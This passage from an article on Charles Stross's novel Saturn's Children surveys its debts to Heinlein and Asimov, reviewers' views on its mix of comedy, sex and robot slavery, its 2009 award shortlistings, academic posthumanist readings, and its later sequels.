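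Stross criticizes Heinlein most sharply over sex. Elhefnawy acknowledges that critics have often attacked *Friday* as sexist. Heinlein's heroine is cheerfully willing to sleep with almost everyone, and even ends up living with one of the men who raped her. Heinlein presents this as her temperament. Freya is just as willing, but she was manufactured to be, which makes it hard not to wonder who designed Friday's good humour. MacLeod writes that Freya is so much a male fantasy that her bare feet can grow high heels.

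The two novels' views of slavery are more alike than they first seem. Heinlein plainly thinks it is wrong to treat artificial persons as property, and his corporations are already sinister. The most powerful, Shipstone, appears on paper as 28 separate companies, so that nobody can tell who owns what, and it resembles the aristos' shell companies. But Stross rejects Heinlein's idea that people who get far enough from Earth and its governments will be free. MacLeod observes that the robots have built the solar system their makers dreamed of in science fiction's Golden Age, and he calls the result one of the most "ethically revolting" societies in the genre. He also enjoyed the novel enormously, and hoped that Stross would next treat *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* just as unsparingly.

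The novel treats Asimov more roughly than Heinlein, because it makes his safety rules the cause of so much misery. But Asimov never claimed that the Laws worked smoothly, and the plot of "Runaround" depends on their failure to do so. In his stories the danger is usually to the humans, or to their confidence in the machine, and the engineers can stop worrying once the robot is behaving properly again. Stross's robot Freya behaves exactly as her makers intended, and the novel explores what that does to her.

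## Reviews, awards and later readings

### Does the comedy carry the slavery theme or bury it?

*Saturn's Children* is a comic thriller about slavery, with a great deal of sex in it. Reviewers disagreed about whether these elements go together. Publishers Weekly began its May 2008 review by remarking that sex "oozes from every page". Its reviewer found a serious message about androids repeating humanity's past mistakes, but thought that Stross "struggles to make it heard over the moans and gunshots". Adrienne Martini of the Baltimore City Paper thought that Stross had something to say about identity and class, but that his ideas "get buried in a labyrinthine plot".

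Cory Doctorow, in his Boing Boing review, treated slavery as the subject of the thriller. Before describing Freya's adventures, he explained how the aristos came to own everyone else, because the adventures depend on it. The reviewer at Reactor, then called Tor.com, also traced the plot to the law that lets robots be owned, and called the result "a nasty environment that gives rise to great dramatic hooks". Under that law, Freya can lose her freedom as well as her life.

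io9's review, now on Gizmodo, comes closest to answering Publishers Weekly. The reviewer lists sex with hotel furniture, with spaceships and in space elevators, and finds none of it very arousing. The reviewer would have liked less silliness and more eroticism, but accepted what Stross seemed to be doing. Freya's makers programmed sex into her as a bodily function, so for her it is "not so much erotic as autonomic". On this reading, the moans are part of the novel's message because they are part of what the Creators did to her.

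A blog review, *Readings — Saturn's Children* (2010), took the sexual theme seriously but thought Stross had failed at it. On an early voyage, the ship protects Freya from the strains of the journey so invasively that the scene resembles rape. The reviewer asked how rape would affect someone programmed to feel desire, and couldn't find an answer in the book. The question is hard because Freya's makers designed her to consent. The reviewer also disliked the coyness of the sex scenes, and wondered why a robot hotel calls itself male when gender has no evident social meaning among robots. The reviewer found the satire of corporations more engaging, but wrote that it "isn't sharp enough to really stand out".

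Abigail Nussbaum, who writes the blog Wrong Questions, doubted that Saturn's Children had much of a message. She credited Stross with an emphasis on agency and free will that he hadn't borrowed from Asimov or Heinlein. But she couldn't tell what he was trying to say beyond "the obvious point that slavery is wrong and free will is good".

Other reviewers saw less of a conflict. In a review for SFFWorld, Rob Bedford thought the book "fairly well balanced" between serious questions, sex and humour, though Stross didn't give clear answers to the questions. Litten, reviewing it for New Zealand's Science Fiction and Fantasy Association, called it both an action thriller and a comedy and said that Stross had "discovered subtlety". Fantasy Literature's reviewer enjoyed it as a fast tour with some entertaining philosophical discussions.

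Doctorow and the Reactor reviewer are right about the plot, because nobody would have much reason to chase Freya if robots couldn't be made to obey. The theme is also explicit. In a passage that Köseoğlu quotes, the narration states that the Creators made robots "not as equals but as slaves". Nussbaum's objection is harder to answer, because stating a theme doesn't develop it, and few readers need a novel to persuade them that slavery is wrong. But she says little about the stranger part of the book, in which Freya longs for the Creators yet comes to oppose their return. Freya may be partly to blame. The Perrynomasia reviewer was fascinated by the question of what Asimov's Laws would mean without humans, and noted that Freya rarely discusses it, even though it influences what every character does.

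### The plot, the heroine and the setting

Doctorow called the novel "tightly plotted", but several reviewers got lost in it. Perrynomasia gave the most useful explanation. Stross's earlier spy stories, such as *The Jennifer Morgue*, set one side clearly against another, while *Saturn's Children* has many factions, and characters keep changing sides. Robots can also carry one another's personalities, so a character the reader trusts may turn out to be someone else. Kara.Reviews also got lost once or twice but thought it "a price worth paying". Nussbaum was less patient, complaining that Stross packs in so much physics, fashion, philosophy and architecture that the turning points disappear. Freya first calls herself a "robot" a couple of hundred pages in, and Nussbaum couldn't tell whether Stross had meant it as a surprise.

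Some of the same readers also had trouble with Freya. Nussbaum called her "an unbelievable person" who mostly lists the things that happen to her. In Nussbaum's view, when Freya finally becomes tougher by absorbing Juliette's memories, she loses what little self she had and turns into a stock figure from spy fiction. Nussbaum recognised that Stross had a reason for making Freya unformed, since Freya defines herself by a purpose she can't fulfil, but didn't think this made her interesting to read about. The Kara.Reviews critic "neared critical frustration" with how often other people manipulate Freya, but felt that she comes into her own in the last act.

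Reactor's reviewer reacted more personally, because they were trying to change their own life after several years of depression and kept wanting to tell Freya that it could be done. This made Freya less sympathetic to the reviewer, but never dull. The reaction also suggests a defence of her passivity, because she is close to suicide when the book begins, and people in that state often don't take charge of events. That doesn't answer Nussbaum's point about Juliette, though. If Freya needs another robot's memories to act, it is hard to say how much of the later courage is hers.

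The ending disappointed people who liked other parts of the book. Jesse Willis of SFFaudio admired the setting but found the ending "rather weak". Nussbaum thought the climax so flat that she was shocked to turn the page and find an epilogue. Perrynomasia said the plot stops at a suitable place but the ideas feel unfinished, and hoped Stross would write more in the same setting.

Another common complaint was that the robots are too much like people. Bedford called Freya "almost too human", and *Readings — Saturn's Children* said much the same about her whole society. Perrynomasia couldn't see how robots could fall in love if nobody had ever created an artificial intelligence. The novel's explanation is that its robots run on copies of the human brain. Kara.Reviews said that such humanlike robots would ordinarily be "a huge red flag" but accepted them here for that reason. Some of their human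 details are useless to a robot, seemingly on purpose. TV Tropes mentions a scene in which Freya, whose makers gave her tears, is alarmed when her vision blurs and she finds herself leaking salt water.

Hardly anyone disliked the setting. Dyer-Bennet counted the "extensive and meticulous worldbuilding" among the book's strengths, and wondered along with Stross what sort of society orphaned robots would build. The Reactor reviewer loved seeing familiar things become strange. To Freya, plants and animals are full of baffling tiny machines, while sharing a dead sister's memories seems normal. Sauve praised Stross for working out how vulnerable a society of Asimov's robots would be without its masters. His one reservation was that Stross had published twelve novels in six years and this one felt "just a bit too familiar".

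### Three awards in 2009

The novel reached the shortlists for the Hugo and Prometheus awards in 2009 and came fourth in the Locus poll, but it won nothing.

The Hugo Awards' *2009 Hugo Awards* lists *Saturn's Children* as one of five nominees for best novel, an award won by Neil Gaiman's *The Graveyard Book*. According to *Hugos 2009*, a blog post on the voting figures, Stross's novel came fourth, behind Doctorow's *Little Brother* and Neal Stephenson's *Anathem* and ahead of John Scalzi's *Zoe's Tale*. Nussbaum reviewed the whole shortlist. She found the list "really, really disappointing" and would happily have replaced at least three of the five books, but she noted that Stross's was the only one written for and about adults.

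Locus (2009) announced in June that *Anathem* had won the Locus Award for best science fiction novel. *Saturn's Children* again came fourth, behind *Anathem*, Iain M. Banks's *Matter* and Greg Bear's *City at the End of Time* (Science Fiction Awards Database, *Locus Awards 2009*).

*Saturn's Children* was also a finalist for the Libertarian Futurist Society's Prometheus Award, a more surprising award for this novel. The society's *2009 Prometheus Awards Finalists Announced* (2009) described the six finalists, chosen from twelve nominations, as "pro-freedom novels". Locus' *Prometheus Awards Announced* (2009) named Cory Doctorow's *Little Brother* as the winner. Doctorow had praised Stross's novel the previous November, and his own book finished ahead of it twice.

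The Libertarian Futurist Society says its award is for fiction about "the possibilities of a free future". Saturn's Children seems to fit, even with so many private slave-owners, because Freya spends the whole book trying not to be owned. A libertarian could easily read it as a warning about what happens when property law doesn't recognise that everyone owns themselves.

### Academic readings

Few literary scholars have written about the novel, and their work came much later. Köseoğlu's chapter appeared in *Edebiyat, Dil ve Kültürde İnsan* (Çelikel, Özbent and colleagues, 2025), a Marmara University collection that grew out of a November 2023 symposium on the human being. Köseoğlu reads the novel through posthumanism, a school of thought that rejects the idea that humans are the centre of the world and rank above everything else in it.

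Köseoğlu argues that human hierarchies survive in *Saturn's Children* because the robots inherited them, whereas a posthumanist might expect a world without humans to be free of such hierarchies. The robots have copies of human minds, and Freya reasons that robots made in the Creators' image must share their selfishness and violence. The aristos treat their slaves as rich humans treat poor ones. The main evidence for this reading is that the robots behave so much like people, which several reviewers saw as a flaw.

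Köseoğlu quotes a good deal of the novel, including passages that add detail about the robots' obedience. Merely imagining disobeying a Creator can make a robot physically ill. The trainers killed templates that showed too much independence, so only the obedient ones were left to copy. Granita has Freya chipped and orders her to obey "with enthusiasm" and to resist anyone who tries to remove the chips. Another character, Daks, estimates that only a tenth of robots own themselves, which supports Reactor's figure of 90% slaves over Gizmodo's 70%.

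The comparison with human class explains less than Köseoğlu suggests. If the aristos are cruel because they take after humans, the slaves ought to be just as cruel, since their minds have the same origin. Köseoğlu also mentions a better explanation, the difference in empathy that Doctorow pointed to. By this account, the Creators unintentionally sorted the robots into future owners and slaves when they decided which ones needed to care about others.

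Köseoğlu also attributes the robots' lack of free will to chips in their brains, and treats Freya's removal of her chips as a revolt of the lower class against its rulers. But her conditioning remains, and poor people in human societies have no equivalent.

Böle (2022) goes further in the title of the chapter *A novel without a human*, calling Stross's book "a Baroque manifesto against objectification of objects". The wording is playful, but it implies that treating the robots as mere things is wrong even though people manufactured them and the law counts them as goods. On that reading, owning robots would itself be wrong, not only the aristos' cruelty. The chapter appears in *(Non)Human Bodies*, a collection edited by Sözalan and Bilgin Tekin and published by Peter Lang in December 2022. In the introduction, Bilgin Tekin draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault to argue that power relations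 are man-made and arbitrary, and criticises the habit of treating humans as subjects and everything else as a commodity. Stross's aristos don't fit neatly into this division, because they aren't human but have taken over the human position and turned other robots into commodities.

Writers on AI safety and AI welfare don't seem to have discussed the novel, although it deals with questions that interest them. Most of the discussion outside science fiction has come from bloggers such as DeLong and Koster.

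### "Bit Rot" and *Neptune's Brood*

Stross wrote *Saturn's Children* to stand alone, but he returned to its universe twice. His short story "Bit Rot" appeared in the anthology *Engineering Infinity* in 2010. It follows Lilith Nakamichi-47, a descendant of Freya, on a long voyage between stars when a disaster strikes the ship and everyone aboard. Lilith shares Freya's surname and number, which suggests that Freya founded her own lineage. Robert Waters of the review magazine Tangent called the story one of the cleverest zombie stories in recent memory. The threat to Lilith comes from damaged robots, which become dangerous without any human order.

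The novel *Neptune's Brood* followed in 2013. It is set much later and in a different solar system, partly on a world covered by an ocean hundreds of kilometres deep. Stross called "Bit Rot" the "missing link" between the two books. The reviewer at SelfAwarePatterns called *Neptune's Brood* a sequel "of sorts" and read *Saturn's Children* first to prepare for it.

By the time of *Neptune's Brood*, somebody has brought humans back. The robots' descendants call them the Fragile, and a church works to spread them to other stars. So many characters in the first novel feared or longed for this return, but it hasn't put humans back in charge. The plot is about debt and fraud between star systems, and the heroine, Krina Alizond-114, is a historian of accounting. Stross had moved on from the question of what a mind owes its makers, and the old devotion to humans now survives mostly in the church.
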